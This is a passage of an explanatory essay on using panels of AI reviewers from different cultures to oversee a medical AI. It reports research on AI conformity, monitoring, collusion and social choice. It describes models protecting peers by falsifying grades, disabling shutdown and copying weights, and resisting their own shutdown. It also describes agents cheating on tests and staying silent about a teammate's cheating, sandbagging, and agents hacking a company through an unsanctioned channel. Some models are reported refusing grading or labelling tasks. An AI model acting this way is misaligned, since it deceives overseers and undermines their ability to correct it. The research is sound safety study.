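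When copies of each model debated freely, the answers that Ni and Zou inferred from the models' internal activity were generally no more accurate than the ones the agents gave. Counting the inferred answers instead of the stated ones would therefore not be a better way to take a panel's vote.

Hiding a model's own first answer from it had a much larger effect. In Ni and Zou's tests, Qwen3.5-4B gave in 89% of the time when its answer was hidden and 8% when it was shown. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma also gave in more often, but Llama gave in less often. Designers who want reviewers to give in less often should probably show each one its earlier verdict, but they would have to test the effect on the models they use.

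### Agents with national identities

The questions in these tests of conformity all had right answers. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, ran an early experiment on questions that people in different countries dispute. Groups of five GPT-3.5 agents with national identities discussed international affairs, such as whether the European Union should admit Ukraine. Each agent answered privately before and after a debate. The researchers kept only agents whose first answers fitted survey results from their countries.

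| First opinions | The agent's side | Changed its private answer | Of those, moved to the group's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | Everyone | 15% | 60% |
| 4 to 1 | Majority | 31% | 68% |
| 4 to 1 | Lone dissenter | 46% | 88% |
| 3 to 2 | Majority | 31% | 69% |
| 3 to 2 | Minority | 44% | 79% |

Nearly half of the lone dissenters changed their private answers, almost all of them to the group's view. Some would have changed anyway, since 15% of agents did so even in groups that agreed from the start. Having an ally hardly helped dissenters keep their answers. In Solomon Asch's 1950s psychology experiments, by contrast, people were far less likely to go along with a wrong majority if one other person also disagreed with it.

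In about a quarter of the groups split four to one, the dissenter kept its view and the group adopted it. Overall, a view's chance of becoming the group's answer roughly matched its share of the first opinions. The agent that spoke first had an outsized influence, so whoever set the speaking order could affect the result. But first speakers in the minority tended to give up this advantage. Many changed their stated view before anyone else had spoken, after reading only which nationalities were present.

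GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current ones may keep their identities better. The newer models that Xu and colleagues tested lost only a little of their diversity after seeing one another's answers, but they exchanged only numbers, not arguments.

### Attempts to rescue the minority

In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic debated 1,754 questions for two rounds. They ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those, about a quarter. Always siding with the dissenter would have greatly lowered accuracy, but perfectly identifying when the dissenter was right would have raised it by 10 percentage points.

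He and colleagues trained a small statistical program to look for them. It used 22 features of each debate, such as whether the dissenter had kept its position, offered new arguments or won any agreement from the others. The program overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, for a net gain of 1.7 points. That figure is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose how readily the program would overturn a majority using the same questions they scored it on.

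Asking another AI to judge made the results worse. GPT-4o read the same debates and overturned 164 majorities, 94 of them wrongly. It had to decide when to overrule a majority that was right three times out of four. The judge that Ki and colleagues used helped more because it was much stronger than the debaters and only had to break ties.

Telling agents to think for themselves doesn't solve the problem either. Hao and colleagues gave this instruction in the 20% of cases where an agent seemed most likely to adopt another's answer. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, and accuracy didn't detectably improve. Choi and colleagues tried the opposite, making agents keep an answer that matched the majority's. This improved debate but prevented the minority from changing the majority's answers, and debate still did no better than voting without it.

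The program that He and colleagues built can't help with contested cases, because it learns from past debates in which somebody knows who was right. To train it on bedside disclosure, the designers would first have to decide which cultures' objections were correct, and so settle the dispute they had built the panel to handle.

A simpler protection is to record each reviewer's verdict before the discussion and again in private afterwards. Baltaji and colleagues found that private questioning recovered some opinions that agents had dropped in front of the group. If a three-to-two split became unanimous, the hospital board could check whether anyone had pointed to new evidence during the discussion.

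### What a lone cultural dissenter can expect

Dissenters on human juries seldom prevail. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reconstructed the first ballots of 225 criminal juries. When the first ballot was split, the initial majority eventually got its verdict about nine times in ten. Hung juries had usually started with a large minority, so a juror who held out alone at the end had probably had allies at the start. Pressure from the majority may not explain all of this, since the side with the stronger evidence would also tend to start with more votes.

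Suppose only the New Zealand reviewer objects to something the medical AI has done. If it has found blank results in the prescription log, it can quote the lines and the others can check them. Debate has worked best on problems like this, where agents can verify each other's arguments. Even so, the best models in the puzzle experiment usually stayed in a wrong majority. It would be safer to let the reviewer send its objection to a person even if it doesn't convince the panel, or to require only one other reviewer to agree first, since a second correct agent made the most difference to GPT-4o.

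If the reviewer objects to telling the family first, it has no log to quote. It can give New Zealand's reasons, but the other four reviewers may understand them and still disagree. It should expect to lose the vote, and may well drop its objection beforehand. The panel would then report that all five cultures accepted the policy, although nobody in New Zealand had changed their mind. For contested cases, the reviewer's verdict before the debate is therefore better evidence of what its culture accepts than its verdict afterwards.

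## Do AIs report one another's faults?

The New Zealand reviewer may find blank results in the prescription log, but the finding is useless unless the reviewer reports it. In the experiments on panels and debates, researchers counted the AIs' answers, which rarely had consequences for another AI. But a reviewer's report may lead overseers to retrain or replace the AI it exposes. In 2026 several groups of researchers measured what AIs do in the reviewer's position.

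### When an honest mark would shut another AI down

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues at the University of California, 2026) tested eight models on office tasks at an invented company. Five models were American (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) and three were Chinese (GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1). In some tasks, the model graded another agent's work, which was bad enough to fail, and a failing grade meant that agent would be shut down. In others, the model managed files, including the other agent's weights, on a server that was about to be shut down.

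Nobody told the models to protect the other agent. They had only a record of how past work with it had gone, given in a company file, the prompt or a stored memory. The record included a trust score out of 10. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an outside replication, lists scores of 9.5 for a cooperative peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one.

All eight models sometimes protected the peer. They raised its marks, switched off the shutdown system or copied its weights to another server, and some marked honestly only when they expected to be watched. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports the highest rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Typical rates were lower. Models also protected uncooperative peers, though less than cooperative ones.

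Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly instead, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal damages oversight less than a false mark, because the overseer knows somebody else has to do the marking.

Having a peer also made models more likely to resist their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown system 1% of the time when it knew of no peer and 31% of the time when it knew of one. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found larger increases in a separate experiment, from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. But of the four models Yang tested, some overrode the shutdown, some refused on principle and some complied fully, so not every model protects a peer in every test.

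### Loyalty, imitation or a staged test?

The Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models do this. They might be playing a role, repeating patterns of human loyalty from their training text, or applying their training against causing harm to software as well. They might also have some preference of their own for keeping AIs running. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion of "something resembling AI solidarity".

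Outside researchers mostly favour more ordinary explanations. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai points out that people tend to protect one another and that models learn from what people write. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thinks that "models are just doing weird things". Other critics suspect that the models recognised the scenarios as tests. Yujin Potter replies that her team described an outcome and never claimed that the models have a motive.

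Google DeepMind had found that models' efforts to save themselves in earlier experiments came largely from prompts that stressed how important the goal was, and nearly disappeared without such language. This related criticism applies less well to Song's work, because she says her team's prompts contained none.

The replication gives the best evidence about the cause. It replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low mark, and kept everything else the same. Across the four models tested this way, protection of people and protection of AIs did not differ significantly. This result fits better with a general reluctance to hurt a colleague, or with imitation of people who feel that reluctance, than with loyalty among AIs in particular.

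It also casts doubt on the headline numbers. The replication covered five of the models and confirmed that better relations generally meant more protection. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash, the model behind the 99.7% figure, differed by more than 20. Potter's team then ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same set-up and also got different results, perhaps because Google had changed the model. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model's published rate will still hold a month later. Letting models reason for longer also changed the rates, increasing protection in Gemini 3 Flash and reducing it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

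Past cooperation matters most for the clinics, because five reviewers that inspect one another every day would build up the kind of record that made models most protective. The designers could withhold that record, rotate the reviewers, and let a reviewer file its finding without knowing what will happen to the AI it reports. They could also usually correct a faulty AI and only rarely delete it, which would help if the models are averse to causing harm.

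### Would an AI protect a model from another developer?

The case for mutual monitoring depends on models from different developers protecting one another less than copies of the same model do. The rates in the original experiment can't show whether this is true, because its three peer conditions varied the peer's record, not its developer. The replication didn't compare developers either. In the best-known transcript, quoted in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro refused to delete "Gemini Agent 2", apparently a model of its own kind.

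The comparison with human employees is discouraging, though indirect, evidence. If a model will falsify a mark to save a nurse's job, its leniency probably doesn't depend on a shared developer or culture. A Nigerian model would then also be lenient when reviewing a Brazilian one.

Studies of AI judges test for a milder kind of favouritism, where a bad mark has no consequences for the model being judged. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely models respond on matters involving children, analysed 7,489 verdicts by AI judges. Judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family, after allowing for how strict each judge was and how good each model's responses were. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) had judges from three model families decide whether AI reviewers had found errors planted in scientific papers, and found no favouritism large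 enough to inflate the results. Judges had less room for leniency in the second study, since a review either mentions the planted error or doesn't. Asking the clinics' reviewers whether a report matches the log should likewise produce less favouritism than asking whether a colleague's work is acceptable.

### When a teammate admits cheating

In the peer-preservation tasks, the other AI's survival was at stake. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested a more ordinary situation, in which an AI learns that a teammate has broken the rules. They set up 420 teams, each with three agents running on the same model and a fourth whose messages they scripted. Each of the three had a programming task with five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions, so an agent could not pass them all honestly. In a third of the teams, the scripted teammate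 said that it had cheated to pass and that "everyone does it". In another third, it said that it had left the bad test failing and explained why. In the rest, it stayed silent.

Nobody asked the agents to report misconduct. The researchers checked whether they mentioned the teammate's cheating in their final reports to the user.

| Model | Cheated, silent teammate | Cheated, honest teammate | Cheated, cheating teammate | Reported the cheating teammate |
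|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% | 20% or less |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% | 20% or less |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% | 20% or less |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% | 20% or less |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | Never read the message |

The two Claude models account for 108 of the 126 reports. GPT-5.6 Sol had no chance to report, because it finished without opening the team chat. Most agents from the other four models read the confession but rarely passed it on; the 240 agents made only 18 reports. The models that reported most were also the ones that never cheated. With only seven models, this could be a coincidence, but an agent that has just done the same thing might well see nothing worth reporting.

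Telling agents that a human auditor read the chat made little difference. The reporting rate was 31% with the warning and 29% without it, and Ozer and colleagues could not rule out that the difference was due to chance. The choice of model affected the rate far more.

A panel drawn from many countries' models would probably include some that report faults and some that don't. Suppose two of the five reviewers report 90% of the faults they see, the other three report 10%, and they decide independently. If one report is enough to bring in a person, the hospital hears of 99% of the faults. If two are needed, it hears of 86%. Under a majority rule, which needs three, it hears of only 22%, because the two reviewers who usually report can't bring in a person without a third.

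The experiment also found that misconduct can spread among AIs that see one another's work. Among agents that cheated, 14% described cheating as normal after hearing the teammate's confession, compared with 3% when the teammate was silent. One Kimi agent reasoned that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", meaning to write the expected answer into the program. DeepSeek, at least, also cheated much less after seeing an honest example. In 60 further teams that mixed models from three companies, the cheating teammate was again associated with more cheating, but the honest one didn't reduce it. There were too few of these teams to show whether mixing companies' models makes a difference.

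### When everyone is responsible for safety

A reviewer might also say nothing because it thinks the matter is someone else's responsibility. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of AIs that had no reason to compete or conspire.

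In the main task, either one agent or a team of nine wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight coders. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

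The team's programs caught fewer cases than those of a single agent running on the same model. The difference was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 1 to 5 for the other two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the difference was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 for the other four. Nobody could have predicted a team's behaviour on one task from its behaviour on the other, or from testing the model alone.

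Srinivasan and colleagues then tried ways to make the teams safer. Having the coders approve one another's work did not reliably help. Neither did using separate reviewers or having the manager review the work, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, it also didn't work to tell every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety and should fix any problem it saw, whoever had caused it.

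Making one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and able to change any part of it, worked better. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager also set out the safety requirements in a document before the work began. The table gives the average improvement over the ordinary team on the sepsis task, across the five models. The last column shows how much of that improvement disappears after accounting for whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it.

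| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 62% |

So most of the team's disadvantage on this task was associated with agents that didn't check the whole program or left its faults alone. The document worked differently, apparently by making each coder more cautious within its own part. The same behaviours appeared on the news task, but they consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. The analysis is also statistical, and teams that test their programs may be more careful in other ways that nobody measured. All the models came from Anthropic.

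A scheme in which everyone monitors everyone resembles the arrangements that failed, except that the coders each had a part to write and the clinics' reviewers would only review. Having no other job might make the reviewers more thorough, but knowing that four others were looking at the same report might make them less so.

Suppose a reviewer working alone would compare 90% of reports with the log. Five reviewers could together cover the same share if each checked only 37%, provided they skipped reports independently (1 − 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.9). If they all skipped the same routine-looking reports, the five would cover no more than one of them alone.

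The remedy is to name one reviewer for each check and give it the power to act. It hardly matters which culture's AI is the reviewer for faults that all five cultures recognize, but it matters a great deal in contested cases. A reviewer with authority over whom doctors tell first, for example, would impose one culture's answer on the other four. The safety document also can't set a rule for bedside disclosure until the five cultures agree on one.

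### How reliably AI audits AI

An AI that is willing and clearly obliged to report faults must still be able to recognise them. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested this on human-labelled logs of AI agents at work. The auditors included GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on their tasks and about 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives the figures as 98% for cheating and 71% to 81% for sandbagging.

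The sandbagging figure may be too optimistic. Most of those agents had been told to sabotage their work, and the researchers then deleted these instructions from the agents' reasoning. An agent that hid its ability without being told to might leave fewer traces. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs at all and so caught no misconduct, though Hall and Thompson think a different prompt would have persuaded them.

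False alarms are the larger problem. OpenTools reports three for every two real catches, and the proportion of false alarms rises as misconduct gets rarer. If the medical AI proposes 10,000 actions and 100 are faulty, an auditor that catches 98% of faults with a 5% false-alarm rate finds 98 of them and wrongly flags 495 sound ones, so about five in six alarms are false. Requiring two auditors to agree would remove some false alarms, but fewer than it would if their errors were independent. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not yet good enough where people need to catch nearly every case.

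In 2026, OpenAI's internal agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and helped one another through an unsanctioned message board they had built. They left behind about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long.

METR, the research organisation that investigated, spent roughly $400,000 on AI to read the transcripts. It warned that its AI analysts were often unreliable and that it had no protection against them deliberately deceiving it. One analyst, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. This could happen to the clinics' reviewers even if they had no loyalty to the medical AI and no deal with it. A reviewer that reads the medical AI's explanation of the blank results before looking at the log may come to accept that explanation, so it would be safer to have the reviewer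 reach a finding from the log first.

Whether an auditor goes easier on models from its own company remains open here too. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study it.

### Rules with penalties

If some AIs will keep quiet together when it suits them, designers could try to penalize silence. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on AI sellers in *Institutional AI*. Two AIs ran rival firms that could each produce the same two goods. In every round, each firm chose how much of each good to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms couldn't talk, but each saw the other's past choices. They could collude by dividing the market so that each dominated one good.

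The researchers compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. Under the first, the firms tried to maximise profit. The second added a written ban on collusion to their prompts. The third replaced the ban with a public list of offences and penalties, enforced by a separate program that contained no language model. The program measured how far the firms had divided the market and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, then suspensions. A firm could regain good standing by returning to competition.

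| | No rules | Written ban | Public rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average collusion, two copies of one model (0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.84 |
| Average collusion, models from two developers (0 to 4) | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and the GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. Penalties worked for every pairing, but not through threat alone, since the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines.

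Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of copies of the same model, or slightly more. This is the most direct evidence against expecting models from different developers to keep one another honest, although all three developers (OpenAI, Google and xAI) are American, and no firm had a cultural identity. The theory of collusion predicts that two firms don't need anything else in common if both can earn more by dividing a market.

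The program penalised much the same patterns that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to measure collusion. They acknowledge that firms might therefore have learned to avoid those patterns while colluding less visibly. They also tested only two firms at a time.

They say collusion is deterred when pS ≥ Δπ, where Δπ is what a firm gains from collusion in each round, p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, and S is the expected cost of the penalty. In the invented payoffs for the Brazilian and Nigerian reviewers, each got 3 when both stayed silent and 1 when both reported, so each gained 2 from their shared silence. If outside checks exposed one silence in five, the penalty for each reviewer would have to be at least 10 to deter silence.

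It is much less clear what would work as a penalty for a reviewer. The firms had instructions to maximise profit, so a fine worked against their goal. A reviewer told to judge by Mexican values has no profit to lose, and the threat of retraining might give it a reason to hide its own faults. Rather than rely on deterrence, the hospital could plant false reports among the real ones, as it might to measure the reviewers' blind spots, and replace any reviewer that noticed one and did not flag it. The planted reports would have to come from an AI that the reviewers had already worked well with, since models were most likely to cover for such a peer.

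## Can the group be fair without full agreement?

A hospital can test its reviewers with planted reports because it knows which reports are false. It can't use that test for the question of whom doctors should tell first about a grave illness, because the cultures disagree about the answer. Arrow's theorem also rules out an ideal method of combining their rankings into one. But the clinics may not need a single ranking. They need an arrangement that every culture can live with, even if each dislikes some of the results.

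To see how such arrangements differ, suppose three of the five reviewers want doctors to tell the family first, and two want them to tell the patient first. All five would tolerate asking every patient in advance. The table gives invented scores, from 0 to 10, for how well each policy fits a reviewer's values.

| | Tell the family first | Ask in advance | Tell the patient first |
|---|---|---|---|
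| Each of the three family-first reviewers | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Each of the two patient-first reviewers | 0 | 7 | 10 |

A majority vote would choose telling the family first, which the patient-first reviewers score at 0.

### A veto for each culture

If the clinics change a policy only when all five reviewers agree, no majority can impose a new rule on a minority. This veto appeals to small cultures, but it doesn't protect them from existing policies they dislike. If the clinics already tell the family first, the family-first reviewers will block both alternatives, even asking in advance, which would lower their score from 10 to 7. The patient-first reviewers will then be stuck with the policy they like least.

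The veto avoids Arrow's theorem because it doesn't produce a consistent ranking. But it can cause deadlock, which becomes more likely with each added culture. If each culture independently had an 80% chance of accepting a proposal, five would all accept it 33% of the time, and twenty about 1% of the time. Outsiders can also exploit a veto easily. In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, one member of parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed, and foreign powers bribed members to do so. Similarly, someone who wanted to stop a new safety rule would have to corrupt only one reviewer.

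Letting reviewers veto individual actions would work even worse here. The patient-first reviewers would stop the medical AI from telling the family, and the family-first reviewers would stop it from telling the patient, so neither would hear the diagnosis.

A milder rule picks the policy whose strongest opponent objects least. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes an early AI system that used this rule to write group statements. In the example, the rule selects asking in advance, whose lowest score is 7. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because the rule uses the strength of preferences, but the scores must share a common scale, and reviewers can gain by exaggerating. If the patient-first reviewers falsely scored asking in advance at 0, telling the patient first would win, because its lowest score is 1.

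### Acts that every culture forbids

The panel could instead agree on a short list of prohibitions and permit everything else. Each reviewer would list the acts its culture forbids, and no AI could do anything that appeared on all five lists. This avoids Arrow's theorem because the panel never ranks the acts it permits. For the same reason, it doesn't settle the bedside dispute. The panel would probably prohibit selling a dying patient a useless cure, but it would permit both telling the family first and telling the patient first.

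Such a list would be an overlapping consensus in Rawls's sense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel points out that some people defend human rights because they hold life sacred, others because they see rights as a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights have promoted welfare. The five reviewers could likewise forbid the useless cure without agreeing on why it is wrong.

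Gabriel thinks it may be too early to speak of a global consensus on AI. Private industry wrote the largest share of the 84 ethics codes he discusses, while Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in them. In his view, a real consensus would have to include those regions, give concrete guidance, and keep people's support once they had seen it in practice. A list that five AIs had just drawn up would not meet the last condition, because people would not yet have seen it in practice.

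A list that everyone consents to could also leave out serious harms. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that a fair negotiation among people with harmful values can end up endorsing those values. They cite World Values Survey results in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe on duty is never justifiable. They also cite an estimate that about 80% of the world's children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. If one culture on the panel tolerated bribery or beating children, that act would be left off the list.

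Kazeev and Phan would therefore set a floor that no culture could negotiate away. AI should aim to be competent while staying accurate, honest and lawful, and cultures could differ on anything within those limits. They answer the charge that this floor is itself Western by saying that each part has an external test. For example, a claim can be checked against the facts, whatever a population prefers. They concede that relying on such tests is a choice rooted in a tradition.

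The floor would decide part of the bedside case. Kazeev and Phan allow an AI to choose how and when it gives information, but not to make things up. So an AI could probably speak to the family first, but it couldn't tell the patient that a tumour was an ulcer, even where people consider that lie a kindness. An external test can show that the statement is false, but not that honesty matters more than mercy. The floor may also miss some of the harms that motivated it. None of its four parts mentions violence, and hitting a child at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. Evidence that beatings harm children would count against an AI that recommended beatings, but only if someone had already chosen children's welfare as the outcome to measure.

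### A guaranteed share of the decisions

If the same three reviewers outvote the same two on ten policies, the minority loses all ten. Proportional rules prevent this by guaranteeing a group that votes together a share of the decisions that matches its size.

One simple version gives each reviewer two credits for the ten decisions. The side with more credits left wins each decision, and its members together spend one credit. The family-first reviewers start with six credits and the patient-first reviewers with four, so the family-first reviewers win six decisions and the patient-first reviewers win four. A reviewer who disagreed with all the others on every question would win two.

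The rule addresses majority dominance, which can occur even when each decision has only two options and Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. But under this rule, identical votes can have different results on different days. If ties go to the larger side, the family-first reviewers win the first three decisions and the patient-first reviewers win the fourth. Whoever sets the agenda could therefore decide who wins on bedside disclosure by placing it first or fourth. The rule also allows contradictory policies. For example, the minority might win a right for patients to read their records, while the majority wins a right for families to decide what patients learn.

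Proportional rules work better when the panel can divide what it is deciding. According to *Habermolt* (2026), Fish and colleagues have worked out guarantees for choosing a set of statements that represents a population's opinions proportionally. A panel that published five statements on disclosure could give three to the majority and two to the minority. Money is also easy to divide. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting donations among charities in proportion to one's confidence in the moral theories that recommend them. They note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in much this way. The clinics could split a training budget like this, but for each patient they would still have to choose who hears the news first.

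### A parliament of bargaining delegates

A minority can also use its votes to bargain for a compromise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a procedure based on such bargaining, the moral parliament, to help one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote.

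Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, add a voting rule that gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a small group can then affect the result, so the others have a reason to bargain with it. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie, 30% to a view that counts pigs but not clams, which favours the linguine, and 10% to a view that counts all animals, which favours the curry. She gives the remaining 20% to a rule against pork, which permits either the linguine or the curry. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates for these views to settle on the curry, because none strongly objects to it, although it is the first choice of few.

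Suppose the five reviewers use this rule and each has one vote. Without a deal, telling the family first has a 60% chance of winning, and telling the patient first has a 40% chance. The family-first reviewers can expect a score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, and the patient-first reviewers can expect 0.4 × 10 = 4. Asking in advance would give every reviewer 7, so both sides gain by agreeing to it.

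Keeping the agreement is harder. If the other four vote for asking in advance, a reviewer that secretly votes for its favourite raises its expected score to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.6. If all five reason this way, they are back to the lottery. The reviewers therefore need some way to hold one another to a deal, but that would also make it easier for them to collude.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers only rules that pick a definite winner, so it doesn't apply to the lottery. Under the lottery, a reviewer that can't make deals does best by voting for its true favourite. However, a policy with little support sometimes wins. Newberry and Ord avoid this by imagining that the delegates bargain as if there will be a lottery, when in fact the option with the most votes will win. They admit that members of a real parliament would eventually realise this, and AI reviewers presumably would too.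 The family-first reviewers would then stop bargaining, because they could win without a deal.

Deciding one question at a time can also keep the parliament cycling through the same options, for the same reason as in Condorcet's paradox, and it prevents useful trades. Suppose the clinics must decide whether the medical AI may use patients' records for research. If the family-first reviewers care most about records and the patient-first reviewers about disclosure, each side could give way on the matter it cares less about. Newberry and Ord note that putting every decision into one negotiation would allow all such trades, but that nobody could work out the result.

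*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) describes an attempt to build a parliament out of language models. Delegates for three moral theories each draft an answer, which the other two then revise. When the question was how twenty castaways should share scarce food, one draft that began as "give to those in need" ended with a portion for everyone, priority for the needy and a reward for useful work. The delegates then score the drafts, and the one with the highest weighted total wins. This scoring brings back the common scale that Newberry and Ord wanted to avoid. Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring step, where their method reduced errors by 57% compared with a simple prompt, so the results don't show whether AI delegates can bargain well.

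One person can use a parliament in their head without persuading anyone else, but Gabriel objects that they would still have to justify their conclusions to others who gave the theories different weights. A panel of cultures faces this problem from the start, because someone has to decide how many delegates each culture gets.

### Each community in charge of its own AI

The five countries could each run their own AI and make common rules only for what affects the others, instead of seeking one policy. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) recommends polycentric governance, with "many legitimate centers of oversight rather than one institutional or moral chokepoint". Communities would adapt AI to their own idea of a good life. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that an AI designed to help people flourish can otherwise become paternalistic, nudging everyone towards its makers'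 values.

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo et al., 2025) compares society to a quilt whose stitching has to hold different patches together. Leibo and colleagues think the important question is how people can live together, and they want AI to follow local norms of what is appropriate. They deny that this is relativism, arguing that methods of learning, adapting and resolving conflict can be studied rigorously even though norms vary.

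Letting each country decide separately avoids Arrow's theorem, but not Sen's paradox if each country cares what the others do. The larger problem is that someone has to decide where one community's business ends. For example, if a man falls ill in Lagos and his only daughter lives in Auckland, both countries have reason to apply their rules to the phone call to her.

Gabriel gives three reasons why local principles aren't enough. A society may endorse practices that oppress some of its members. Decent societies with different morals still come into conflict. And AI may be a global technology that countries can't easily divide into local versions.

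The result also depends on whether countries or individual patients decide. If countries decide, doctors in some of them will tell the family first, whereas leaving it to patients means adopting the policy of asking each one in advance. Laukkonen and colleagues want both individuals and communities to keep control, but this case shows that they can't always both have it. If a woman wants to hear her own diagnosis in a country where doctors tell the family first, she needs a right against her community, enforced by some other authority.

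### The Habermas Machine

Communities that run their own AIs still need some common rules, and an AI might help people write them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a mediator they called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In total, 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom took part. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in four steps:

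1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted possible group statements. A second predicted how each person would rank them, and the system used these predictions to hold a simulated election.
3. The participants ranked the leading drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The system produced revised statements. The participants ranked these too, then chose between the original winner and the revised one.

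The election method keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, though it breaks Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing a statement the others preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement over the human's 56% of the time, though the human mediators were amateurs. Discussion through the AI also brought people's views closer together. In one set, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. When people only read one another's opinions, agreement didn't change.

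Tessler and colleagues also measured how much weight the statements gave to minority views. On average, 29% of a group was in the minority. Minority views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. The participants themselves still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. Majorities grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions, and minorities grew in 20% to 26%.

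The researchers repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 people, who met online for an hour a week for three weeks. Opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions.

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
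| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three shifts is weaker, and opinions on Brexit did not move at all.

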